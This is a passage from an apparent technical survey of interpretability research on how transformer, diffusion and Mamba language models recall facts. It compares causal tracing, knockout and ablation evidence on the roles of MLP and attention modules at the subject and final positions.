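The correct answer often isn't among the 50. Geva and colleagues took cases where attention at the final position had promoted the answer to first place, and checked the same token's rank in the subject's vector. Its average rank was 999.5. A few very large rank numbers could inflate that average, but it suggests that the attributes rate mostly counts words other than the answer. A vector could lose "Rangers" and "jersey" and still let a later attention head produce "hockey". It could also keep most of its related words but lose the one detail needed to answer the question.

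Models with richer subject vectors don't always answer more reliably. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) measured the attributes rate in LLaMA and several instruction-tuned versions of it. All the tuned versions had a higher rate than the original, but some were equally or less consistent on ParaRel, which tests whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes.

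In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention module at the final position onto the vocabulary and recorded an *extraction event* whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, 68.2% of prompts had at least one such event. They then replaced the later attention modules' input at all the subject's tokens with the vectors from an earlier layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20).

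Attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often when the subject vector had not yet gone through the early and middle layers, which links enrichment to answering. Using similarly early vectors at the other positions had a weaker effect, so the words around the subject seem to be ready much earlier.

But the link is weaker than it might seem from the 88%. At every position, the first layer made a large difference, so much of the necessary processing happens in a single layer. The substitution also replaced the whole residual stream at the subject's tokens, including what attention had added there, so the 50% isn't due to MLPs alone. An extraction event also doesn't determine the model's final answer, since later modules could restore or override it.

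The most direct experiment is to zero the MLP outputs at the subject position and measure the effect on the answer. Park and Jo did this in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, again ten layers at a time, and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct object fell. It fell most when they zeroed the early and middle layers, and less for later layers. In these models, at least, the MLPs at this position matter for the answer as well as for the list of related words. However, diffusion models differ from GPT-2 in a way that affects how to interpret the whole stage.

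### Gathering before the question is known

When the subject comes first in a prompt, the causal mask keeps information about the question out of the subject's vector. Early MLPs at "Needle" can therefore at most make "Seattle" available along with much other information. This is consistent with a vector in which dozens of related words rank near the top and the eventual answer often ranks far below them.

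This stage is therefore closer to retrieving general information about the subject before the model takes the question into account. It does more than parse the name, since "NHL" and "Rangers" go beyond identifying Mark Messier, but it does not select the answer.

The processing stage changes in masked diffusion language models, which have no causal attention mask. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so every position can attend to both earlier and later words. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B. They replaced the subject with mask tokens in the corrupted run, restored clean activations, and reported the recovery as a share of the total effect.

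Restoring a single MLP layer recovered no more than about 3%. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together recovered 78%, and adding the attention module of layer 0 raised this to 94%. This attention module kept 84% of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words in layer 0, but only 21% when they could attend only to the subject's own tokens. The wording of the relation therefore enters the subject's vector before the early MLPs process it, so the look-up depends on the question from the start.

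Park and Jo also traced an instruction-tuned version of LLaDA-8B and located the effect in the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, the same place as in the GPT-style models. Only LLaDA's MLPs have access to the question at that position, so mapping where interventions matter can't show whether the MLPs have that access.

Gathering attributes without regard to the question thus results from causal masking and word order, and transformers don't have to do it to recall facts. A GPT-style model might also retrieve more selectively when the prompt states the relation first. The attributes-rate results can't show whether it does, because they combine prompts of both orders.

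### Middle layers or early layers, MLPs or attention

Meng et al. and Geva et al. agree that MLPs matter more than attention at the subject position, but they disagree about where the fact is stored. Meng et al. think it is stored in the weights of the middle MLPs and that attention only copies the result. Geva et al. think the early MLPs store facts too, and that attention heads in the upper layers often store the specific link between subject and answer.

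Their evidence for the second point comes from the heads' weights. They checked whether any head, given the embedding of one of the subject's tokens, would rank the answer among its top ten outputs. They found such a head for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. This method is approximate, since in a real run a head receives the enriched vector and not the bare embedding. They also found no such link in most extraction events, so many answers may depend on what the MLPs supplied. Both accounts could be partly right. For some subjects the MLPs may add an answer such as "Seattle" to the vector, and for others an attention head may produce it from more general information.

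The disagreement about layers is probably smaller than it looks. Some of it arises because the two papers label their windows differently. It could also matter that one method restores outputs while the other removes them. Outputs restored at layers 13 to 22 come from a clean run, so they already include the effects of layers 0 to 12, and restoration will tend to make the later steps of a chain look more important. Ablation will tend to favor the earlier steps, because zeroing an early window removes its output from what all the later modules receive.

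One paper also measured the answer's probability, while the other counted related words. Park and Jo come close to isolating this difference, because they scored both interventions on the correct answer and used the same centred ten-layer windows. The layer-by-layer results of restoring and zeroing MLPs then nearly matched, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, much of the gap between "early" and "middle" comes from what the papers measured and how they labelled their windows. Related words may appear in the subject's vector some layers before the information the answer depends on.

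## Early attention at the subject position

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model can't usefully add facts about Seattle at the token "Space", because the full name could be "Space Station" or "Space Jam" rather than "Space Needle". The model can add those facts at "Needle", but only if attention has brought over the information that the previous word was "Space". Some attention at the subject position must therefore matter for most multi-token names. Experiments need to test how early this happens and whether attention also supplies facts about the subject, a role the last section credited mainly to the MLPs.

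### The early-attention effect in GPT-J

In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs at the subject position recovered little of the answer's probability. But in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J's earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, using the same noise and ten-layer windows as the GPT-2 XL study. They think GPT-J is "recognizing and chunking" the name there, joining its tokens into one unit.

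They then ran the severing test. Freezing the later attention modules at the subject position hardly changed the recovery, but freezing the MLPs there greatly reduced it, up to about layer 8. They concluded that attention at this position is not an important mediator of recall, and chose to edit facts in the MLPs of layers 3 to 8.

The conclusion is plausible, but the severing test is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The other tokens of the name stay noised during the restored run. If the experimenter restores only the vector at "Needle", attention there can still collect only a corrupted "Space", so freezing it at its corrupted output changes very little. The test could give this result even if the model needed attention to identify the building.

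Restoring attention's outputs, by contrast, brings information about "Space" into the damaged run, because the model computed those outputs in the clean run, when "Space" was intact. A module that mainly collects the rest of the name should therefore show a large restoration effect and almost no severing effect, as happened in GPT-J.

### Assembling a word from its pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the joining step directly in Llama 2 7B, using ordinary words instead of names. They took words that the tokenizer stores as one token and split them into pieces, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then measured *canonicity*, the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the unsplit word.

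The score tracks how often the model predicts the same next token after a split word as after the intact word. The top predictions matched 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest scores and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Some splits work much better than others. "Po" plus "or" scores 0.91, while "err" plus "or" scores 0.48. Both end in the same piece, so the vector at "or" starts out the same in both runs, and only attention can make it differ. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. Copying it in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap. The late vector moved towards "poor" although the input spelled "error".

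The next test used pairs that share the first token, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". The same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 MLP's output closed 53%. So attention passes on the identity of the first token, and the MLP combines it with the token already at that position.

The attention patch did much less for ordinary word sequences. It closed 6% of the gap between "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on a comparable measure. Most of the signal came from three heads, whose outputs aligned only very slightly with the direction of the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053). The assembled word first appears after the MLP.

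Zeroing the layer-1 MLP's output at the last piece cut the average score from 0.95 to 0.78. No other MLP had a larger effect, though zeroing the layer-0 MLP lowered the score by a similar amount. Zeroing any MLP after layer 3 left the score above 0.93. The 0.78 is still far above the 0.48 for "err" plus "or", so the model assembles much of the word without the layer-1 MLP.

Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP's output up gradually from zero, and the score rose smoothly. They conclude from this that the MLP does not retrieve a stored entry for the word. That seems too strong, because scaling the output of a look-up could also produce a smooth rise.

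Longer words take more layers. For two-piece words, the vector at the last piece had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2, and for six-piece words by layer 6. The middle pieces help relay information about the first one. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, the score fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

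This may explain part of the contrast between GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, and GPT-2, which uses learned positions. It also makes it more likely that part of the 88% fall in related words comes from a failure to recognise the name. The earliest window that Geva and colleagues set to zero in GPT-2 covers ten layers, roughly the range in which a model of this type is still joining tokens.

All of this evidence comes from words that also exist as a single token. Busigin and Pinter had to leave out words without a single-token form, which include most of the names in factual recall experiments, and they say the mechanism for those words is still an open question.

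*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses only GPT-2's weights to calculate how strongly the model's first-layer heads should link pairs of tokens. Some heads strongly link "iens" back to "sap", as in "sapiens", and others link the two tokens of an entity, including people's names. The weights show that these heads can join the tokens of a name, but only an intervention could show whether the model's answers depend on them.

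*Too Late to Recall* (2025) gives some evidence of that dependence. It uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients, and finds that early attention and early MLPs at the entity's tokens both matter in every language model it tests.

### Seventeen models and a conflict between methods

Choe and colleagues asked whether MLPs dominate at the subject position outside the GPT family. They studied 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. The models include GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models, as well as DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are Qwen or LLaMA models further trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model.

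The first experiment restored clean module outputs in runs with noised inputs, as in the original causal tracing. At the last subject token, the early MLPs had the larger effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while the early attention modules had the larger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model distilled into it.

The severing test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to choose which layers to sever. In the two Qwen-based models, attention's effects were concentrated in the fourth layer. The previous section gave the share of the indirect effect lost when they severed MLPs, and the table adds the results for attention.

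| Model | Stronger early restoration effect | Loss when severing attention | Loss when severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

Severing attention did the most damage in GPT-2 XL, where restoring it had seemed less important, and none in the distilled Qwen model, where restoring it had seemed most important. Choe and colleagues suggest that severing one attention layer doesn't suppress attention enough, because information can take other paths.

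That may be part of it, but attention also has little clean information to collect from a corrupted name, which is the simpler explanation from GPT-J. On that explanation, the two tests don't really conflict, because only the restoration test brings in what attention collected from an intact name.

Choe and colleagues used zero ablation, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured the *objects rate*, a variant of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate that also counts near matches. A token counts if its cosine similarity to one of the Wikipedia words is at least 0.7 in a separate model's embeddings. For example, "combat" matches "fight" (0.71), but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68).

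Zeroing the early MLPs substantially lowered the rate in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention also lowered it substantially. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen-based models store a substantial portion of their factual associations in early attention.

The other models fit less neatly:

- In GPT-2 large, restoring early attention had a considerable effect, although the other GPT models mostly followed the MLP pattern.
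- In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention at the last subject token had no clear effect, but zeroing the early attention layers clearly lowered the objects rate.
- The DeepSeek model distilled into LLaMA-8B followed the MLP pattern, the one distilled into Qwen-14B depended on both modules, and the one distilled into Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results.

Across the larger set of Qwen models, the restoration tests pointed to both attention and MLPs, so it is too simple to say that Qwen uses attention and the other models use MLPs.

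Choe and colleagues also could not find a design feature that explains the difference. Qwen and LLaMA both use rotary position encoding and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and both have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens. MLP size and the number of heads don't separate the two groups either.

### Subjects of a single token

If early attention only joins the tokens of a name, its effect should disappear when the name is a single token. Choe and colleagues tested this with 100 rewritten CounterFact prompts. The early MLPs still dominated in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT family, so joining tokens does not fully explain its effect in the Qwen-based models.

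In all four models, the effect also grew at the token right after the subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that a one-token name leaves too few positions for knowledge to build up, so that some of it builds up at the next token instead.

The single-token result doesn't show that attention stores facts. A position can attend to itself, so the clean attention output at a one-token subject may contain a transformed copy of that token. Restoring this output after noise has corrupted the subject's embedding would put information about the token's identity back into the residual stream, and later MLPs could use it to retrieve the facts. If so, the experiment partly measures how strongly Qwen's early heads copy the current token.

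Attention can also bring in information from words before the subject, including the relation in prompts that state it first. Blocking the subject's attention to itself and, separately, to the earlier words would help distinguish these explanations.

### Storage in attention or dependence on it

These results show that some models depend on early attention at the subject position, but not that attention stores the facts. Zeroing attention would remove related words from the top 50 even if the facts were stored elsewhere, because the model couldn't identify which "Needle" the prompt means and so couldn't produce words about the Space Needle.

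Severing MLPs in Qwen removed 84% of the indirect effect, which suggests that MLPs supply the facts even there. If early attention supplied them, a clean subject vector taken after those attention layers should be useful without much help from later MLPs. But some of the drop could come from severing MLPs that help to identify the subject, so this evidence is not decisive.

Editing experiments support the same conclusion. In GPT-J, which has the early-attention effect, Meng and colleagues found that writing new facts into attention weights worked considerably worse than writing them into MLP weights. Choe and colleagues recommend that editors of Qwen-based models target attention more than MLPs. However, Park and Jo changed only the MLP weights in four layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and the edited model produced the new object for all 500 facts in their test. This weakens the case for editing attention,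 although a successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in the same place (discussed in a later section).

Most likely, early attention in the GPT-style models collects the information the MLPs need to identify the subject, and the MLPs do most of the retrieval. Qwen's attention may do something more, but nobody has yet shown what.

### What early attention carries in diffusion models

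The previous section covered two studies of masked diffusion models, which have no causal mask. The studies largely agree about the MLPs but describe early attention differently.

Guo and colleagues restored clean outputs across the whole subject in LLaDA-8B, and they also tested layer 0's two modules on their own. As a share of the total effect, the recovery was:

| Restored at the subject | Recovery |
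|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

The MLPs' clean outputs already include whatever layer-0 attention contributed, so the 0.781 doesn't mean that the MLPs can do most of the processing without attention. The 0.238 also depends on the MLPs, which process the restored attention output in the layers above.

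Guo and colleagues tested which connections carry layer 0's effect. As the previous section described, most of the effect remained when the subject could attend only to the relation words. Only 3% remained when each subject token could attend only to itself, so copying the current token, one possible explanation for Qwen, accounts for almost nothing here. Combining the name's own tokens accounts for at most 21%, and given the uncertainty, the true figure could be close to zero.

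The restoration figures are a little hard to interpret because the relation words are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs. Their vectors in layer 0 are therefore identical in both runs, and the subject can only change how much attention each relation word gets there.

A retrieval experiment gives clearer evidence that the relation's wording enters the subject's vector. Guo and colleagues used that vector to search a collection of short factual statements that covered four relations for each entity. When they subtracted the relation words' contribution through the first attention layer, the search still retrieved statements about the right entity every time, but matched the right relation only one time in four, which is chance level. When they substituted the contribution of a different relation, the results shifted towards that relation.

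Park and Jo used noise instead of mask tokens, restored one token position at a time, and grouped modules into ten-layer windows. They compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, which has the same depth and a similar size, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were Dream's starting point. The early MLP site appeared in all four models, but its effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak effect was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, depending on the confidence level.

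Across the studies, early MLPs at the subject account for most of the recovery, whether or not the model has a causal mask. But Guo and colleagues found that layer-0 attention was the most effective single module in LLaDA, while Park and Jo report that early attention made a secondary contribution only in Qwen and Dream.

The difference in methods could explain this. In LLaDA, no single MLP recovers more than about 0.03, so restoring one module at a time makes layer-0 attention look dominant. Restoring eight MLPs together reverses the ranking. A similar difference may explain the disagreement about Qwen. Choe and colleagues found attention's effect concentrated in one layer and called attention the main site, while Park and Jo restored ten layers at once and called the MLPs the main site.

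Dream is the hardest case to interpret. Guo and colleagues found an early-attention effect of about 0.25 in Dream's layers 0 to 5, and count it as a replication of the LLaDA result. Park and Jo regard the effect as consistent with Dream's origin in Qwen. When the subject comes first in the prompt, Qwen's early attention can't carry the relation to the subject position, because the causal mask hides the later words. If Dream inherited the effect from Qwen, at least part of it may have nothing to do with the relation. Guo and colleagues did their connection-by-connection test on LLaDA, and repeating it on Dream would show whether Dream's early attention also carries the relation.

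## Attention and MLP modules at the final position

By the upper-middle layers, the vector at "Needle" carries a lot of information about the Space Needle, but the model predicts the next token from the vector at "of". Papers on this last stretch make three different claims about the final position, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another:

- The answer is *readable* there. A researcher can recover "Seattle" from a vector at "of", for instance by projecting it onto the vocabulary.
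- The answer *arrives* there. Attention at "of" brings in information from another position that already singles out "Seattle".
- The model *computes* the answer there. What comes in is less specific, perhaps many facts about the building plus the request for a city, and the modules at "of" turn it into "Seattle".

Attention knockout alone can't show whether the final position, "of", receives the answer "Seattle" or computes it from other information it receives.

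### Blocking attention to the subject and to the other words

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to any of the subject's tokens within a window of layers, and moved that window up through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The answer's probability fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops when the window was in the middle-upper layers.

Blocking the non-subject tokens instead lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this drop came from blocking them in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation first and then the subject. Wang et al. and Agarwal found the same order using other methods.

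Most of what the subject contributes comes from its last token. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The probability usually stayed about the same if the unblocked token was the last one, but typically fell by half or more if it was an earlier one.

Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking the first token of the text, which GPT-like models depend on whatever it is. When a prompt begins with the subject, blocking the subject also cuts the final position off from that token. With the first token left open, the largest drop was 40%. The other words also had less effect. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking them lowered the probability by about 20% when the first token was also blocked, but by less than 5% when it was open. The 40% is probably closer to the subject's real contribution, although this measurement leaves one subject token open in prompts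 that begin with the subject. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a knockout study of how a model chooses between named options, recommends the more general precaution of blocking other kinds of edge in the same layers for comparison.

Information about the relation also seems to reach the final position gradually, over several layers. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the non-subject tokens in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the probability of the model's prediction hardly changed. It fell further as they blocked more consecutive layers.

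### Routes that a blocked edge leaves open

Even with knockout, information from the subject can still reach the final position through earlier layers or through the words in between. Geva and colleagues call the first of these information leakage. They point out that an edge is critical if cutting it does damage, even when some information reaches the final position another way. That is right, but a small drop after knockout doesn't show that the final position can do without the subject.

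*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model that writes its answers as a list of letters. The comma after each answer depends on information from that answer. When the comma couldn't attend to the answer at all, the model repeated the letter 68% of the time. But the comma attends to the answer in two separate ranges of layers, and either is enough, so blocking attention in a window that covers only one range could make the connection look unimportant.

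The direct route can also depend on the indirect ones. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short texts that mention a name and then ask for it. They let the final position attend to the name but stopped the words in between from attending to it. They set the blocked attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the weights on other tokens did not increase as they do in ordinary knockout.

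Almost half the time, the model then gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or none. In those two templates, the final position attended much less to the name in the late layers than before. When He and colleagues reset that attention to its normal strength, nearly all the outputs named the right person again. Letting the words between the name and the final position attend to the name in two early layers also helped a lot.

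Those words seem to have done more to affect where the final position attended than to carry the name. Copying a name from the prompt is a different task from recalling a fact, so factual recall may not work this way. If it does, there is no clean way to divide the subject's effect into a direct part and a relayed part.

### The same test in Mamba

Mamba models have no attention modules and move information between tokens through the running state of their state-space modules. The output at position $i$ can still be written as a weighted sum over earlier positions, where the weight on position $j$ is

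$$M_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_t A_t \right) B_j$$

Here $B_j$ determines how token $j$ enters the state, each $A_t$ determines how much of the state remains after a step between the two tokens, and $C_i$ determines what position $i$ receives from the state. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) sets chosen entries of $M$ to zero. It uses 672 CounterFact prompts that all the compared models complete correctly, so differences between models can't come from different prompts.

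In both the Mamba models and GPT-2, blocking the route from the subject to the final position hurt factual recall most in the late-intermediate layers. The transformers depended on the relation's tokens in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later ones. The Mamba models also had no special dependence on the first token, possibly because the entries of $M$ need not sum to one. Factual recall may therefore not require processing the relation before the subject, as transformers do.

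The slowly decaying parts of the state seem to carry the information about the subject. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the features had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest-decaying third had little effect.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the final position's route to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result is hard to explain, and they leave it to future work. It shows that blocking a route can have a large effect even if the route doesn't help produce the answer, and that a knockout can improve a model's score while disrupting its normal processing.

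### What attention brings to the final position

The relation is fairly easy to find in what the attention modules add at the final position. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, took each head's output just before the model wrote the object of a sentence, and trained a linear classifier to tell which of five relations the sentence expressed. With five training examples per relation, the classifier was right up to 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifier could use only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first-mentioned entity, here the subject. Most of the readable information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, which fits the knockout results.

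A classifier like this can only show that something is readable. Popovič and Färber stress that tracing its decisions back to heads and tokens explains the classifier, not the language model's own computation. A low score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. With 16 relations to choose from, the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". They note that relations may overlap inside the vector, which would prevent a linear classifier from separating them even when the model picks the right object.

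Geva and colleagues counted extraction events, in which the top token of a module's output is the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, most of the attention events occurred in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject does the most damage. Attention had at least one event on 68.2% of prompts, and MLPs had at least one on 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% for attention and 41% for MLPs.

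In GPT-2, an attention module extracted the answer before the MLP did in 17.4% of cases, and in another 10.2% no attention module extracted it. These seem to be shares of all prompts, since together they nearly account for the 31.3%. So MLPs sometimes produce the answer first, but more often they repeat what attention has already added.

Geva and colleagues then counted attention's extraction events again while blocking attention from the final position:

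| What the final position can't attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

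When the final position can attend only to itself, a third of GPT-2's prompts still have an extraction event, although the word "of" can't supply "Seattle" on its own. Information about the subject must have reached that position in layers that the block didn't cover and stayed in its vector, where later heads could use it. This probably also explains the 30.2% that remains when the subject is blocked, so that figure doesn't mean that 30% of the answers are independent of the subject.

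At these events, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector is 999.5. This is the strongest sign that attention does more than copy that vector, because if it only copied, the top token in its output would be some other word related to the subject. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention promotes the requested attribute over many competitors.

That seems likely, but the rank measures only how prominent the answer is in the vocabulary projection. Each head multiplies the subject's vector by its own fixed matrix. The vector could already encode "Seattle" clearly in a form that suits this matrix, even if "Seattle" ranks low in the vocabulary projection. The head would then be translating a stored answer more than selecting one from many. To show that the head selects, an experiment has to change the question and check whether the head's output changes too.

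### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) ran a similar experiment, mainly on Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts on ten relations. They multiplied each module's output at the final position by the vocabulary matrix to estimate how much it adds directly to each token's logit, a method called *direct logit attribution*. Because an attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, they could also split its contribution by source token.

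Some heads, called subject heads, contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer through the subject's tokens as through the relation's. These heads often don't adapt to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still substantially promoted "basketball". The question can affect how strongly such a head attends to the subject, but the head extracts the same kind of attribute each time.

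Relation heads, by contrast, promoted many countries when the question asked for a country, and did so about equally whatever the subject was. The MLPs at the final position also promoted a wide range of countries or sports, but they promoted the correct one somewhat less than the incorrect ones.

The answer can have the highest logit even though none of these contributions singles it out. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" on a prompt about the Colosseum, and the modules that respond to the relation add 3 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets a total of 6 and the other two get 3, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as probable as either. In the real model, the top three tokens for "The Colosseum is in the country of" were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order. As this account predicts, the second and third tokens were another country and another fact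 about the Colosseum.

A third group, mixed heads, attends to both the subject and the relation. These heads extracted the correct answer more than other countries, from the relation's tokens as well as the subject's. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this to subject information that spread to the relation's tokens in earlier layers. They did not study this spread rigorously, but it would be the kind of route through intermediate words that knockout of the subject leaves open.

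On the additive account, an MLP that adds the same amount to the logits of thirty countries will rarely have the correct one as its top token, so it would almost never count as extracting the answer. Yet without that MLP, the model's top answer might be "Rome" instead of "Italy". The 31.3% extraction rate for MLPs is therefore a poor guide to how much they matter, and the same is true of the rate for relation heads.

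The study is small, though, and mostly covers common categories such as sports and countries. Direct logit attribution also leaves out what a module contributes through later modules. Chughtai and colleagues did not try to rank the mechanisms by importance. They found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two models in which Geva and colleagues counted extraction events.

### Questions with several answers

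Lists make the MLPs' role easier to see, because a model that has just written "Beijing" must name a different Chinese city next. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were right. For Llama, this left 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists, so the results describe subjects about which the models answer accurately.

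When the module outputs at the final position were projected onto the vocabulary at each step of the list, attention in the middle layers mainly promoted the subject ("China") and only slightly promoted the answers. From the middle layers on, the MLPs promoted all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28, both kinds of module lowered the logits of the answers already in the list. The model therefore seems to recall the whole set at every step and then suppress the answers it has already given.

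To test whether the MLPs use information from the subject, Yan and Jia blocked the final position's attention to the subject in every layer and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = U\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(m^{(l)}\right) - U\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(m'^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $m^{(l)}$ is the normal output at the final position, $m'^{(l)}$ is the output with the block in place, LN is the model's last normalisation step, and $U$ is the vocabulary matrix. The difference was positive for all three answers from the middle layers on, so the MLPs promoted them partly because of information that attention had carried from the subject.

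Earlier answers turned out to have two opposite effects. Blocking attention to them made the late MLPs suppress them less, as expected, but it also reduced the MLPs' support for the answers still to come. Having written "Beijing" apparently helps the model to recall "Shanghai". (When Yan and Jia blocked the final position's attention to itself, the late MLPs promoted the answers more strongly, a form of compensation that a later section covers.)

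Causal tracing supports the view that attention and MLP modules have different roles. Yan and Jia added noise to the subject, then restored modules at different layers and positions. Restoring attention recovered the most probability in the middle layers at the final position. For MLPs, recovery was greatest in the early layers at the subject and the late layers at the final position. The effect of restoring late MLPs doesn't follow from the architecture, unlike the effect of restoring a residual-stream vector in the top layers.

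These results seem to conflict with those of Geva and colleagues, in which attention extracts the answer more often than MLPs do. Some of the conflict comes from the measures, since an attention module whose top token is "China" doesn't count as extracting "Beijing", even if later MLPs depend heavily on it. The kind of question also matters, since attention promoted the answers fairly clearly for cities but much less for songs and films. Even within one model, attention may bring something close to the answer for some relations and little more than the subject's identity for others.

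The results for MLPs also disagree. Their direct effect hardly depended on the subject in Pythia, but it did in Llama and Mistral. However, Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the model's three answers, not cities in other countries, so the MLPs they studied could be promoting cities in general and Chinese cities somewhat more.

### Whether the model computes the answer there

An MLP at the final position that promotes "Beijing" might retrieve it from its own weights, using the information that the subject is China. Or it might amplify a weak "Beijing" signal that attention has already brought in, in a form the projection misses. Yan and Jia say they can't reliably tell these apart, particularly if the model stores the same knowledge in several places.

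Wang and colleagues provided better evidence by transplanting a relation into the final position of a prompt about another subject. The causal mask had kept that relation out of the subject's vector, so the model must have selected the requested attribute later, using the relation at the final position. This supports the claim that the model computes the answer there, at least in the sense that it combines two inputs, neither of which determines the answer alone. On the additive account, however, the model could combine them by summing in the residual stream, and then no single module at the final position would compute the answer.

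Processing at the subject position may finish quite early. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B and copied it into all the layers above. For most facts, the models still gave the right answer when the freeze began in the early-middle layers. Hochman and colleagues take this to mean that the attribute is fully available by then. But a model could also answer correctly if the frozen vector only identified Angela Merkel and modules at later positions could derive "German" from it.

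They also passed the subject's vector through only some of the layers, and gave the skipped layers vectors from a prompt about somebody else. For most facts, at least two sets of layers were enough to produce the right answer. The alternative sets were longer and extended to later layers than the one the model normally uses. So a layer that can produce an answer under intervention may not be involved in producing it in an ordinary run.

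## Arithmetic, retrieved text and images

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that name a subject and ask for a stored fact about it. On these prompts, early MLPs at the subject position do much of the processing before it moves to the final position. A sum has no subject with stored facts, a question about a story already has its answer in the prompt, and a photograph of a building gives the model no name to process. Researchers have run similar interventions on all three, and the division of processing between positions changes considerably.

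### When addition stops needing other tokens

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The model has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it answers in one step, and it is right about 99% of the time.

Yan zeroed the attention outputs at every position, from a chosen layer to the top of the model, and left the MLPs in place. On sums that the model normally gets right, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher when the zeroing began at layer 17, but fell to about zero when it began at layer 16 or lower, counting layers from 0. (Yan's table puts the change one layer higher, which fits if the table counts from 1.) Information moves between tokens only through attention, so by layer 17 the final position holds all the information needed to produce the answer.

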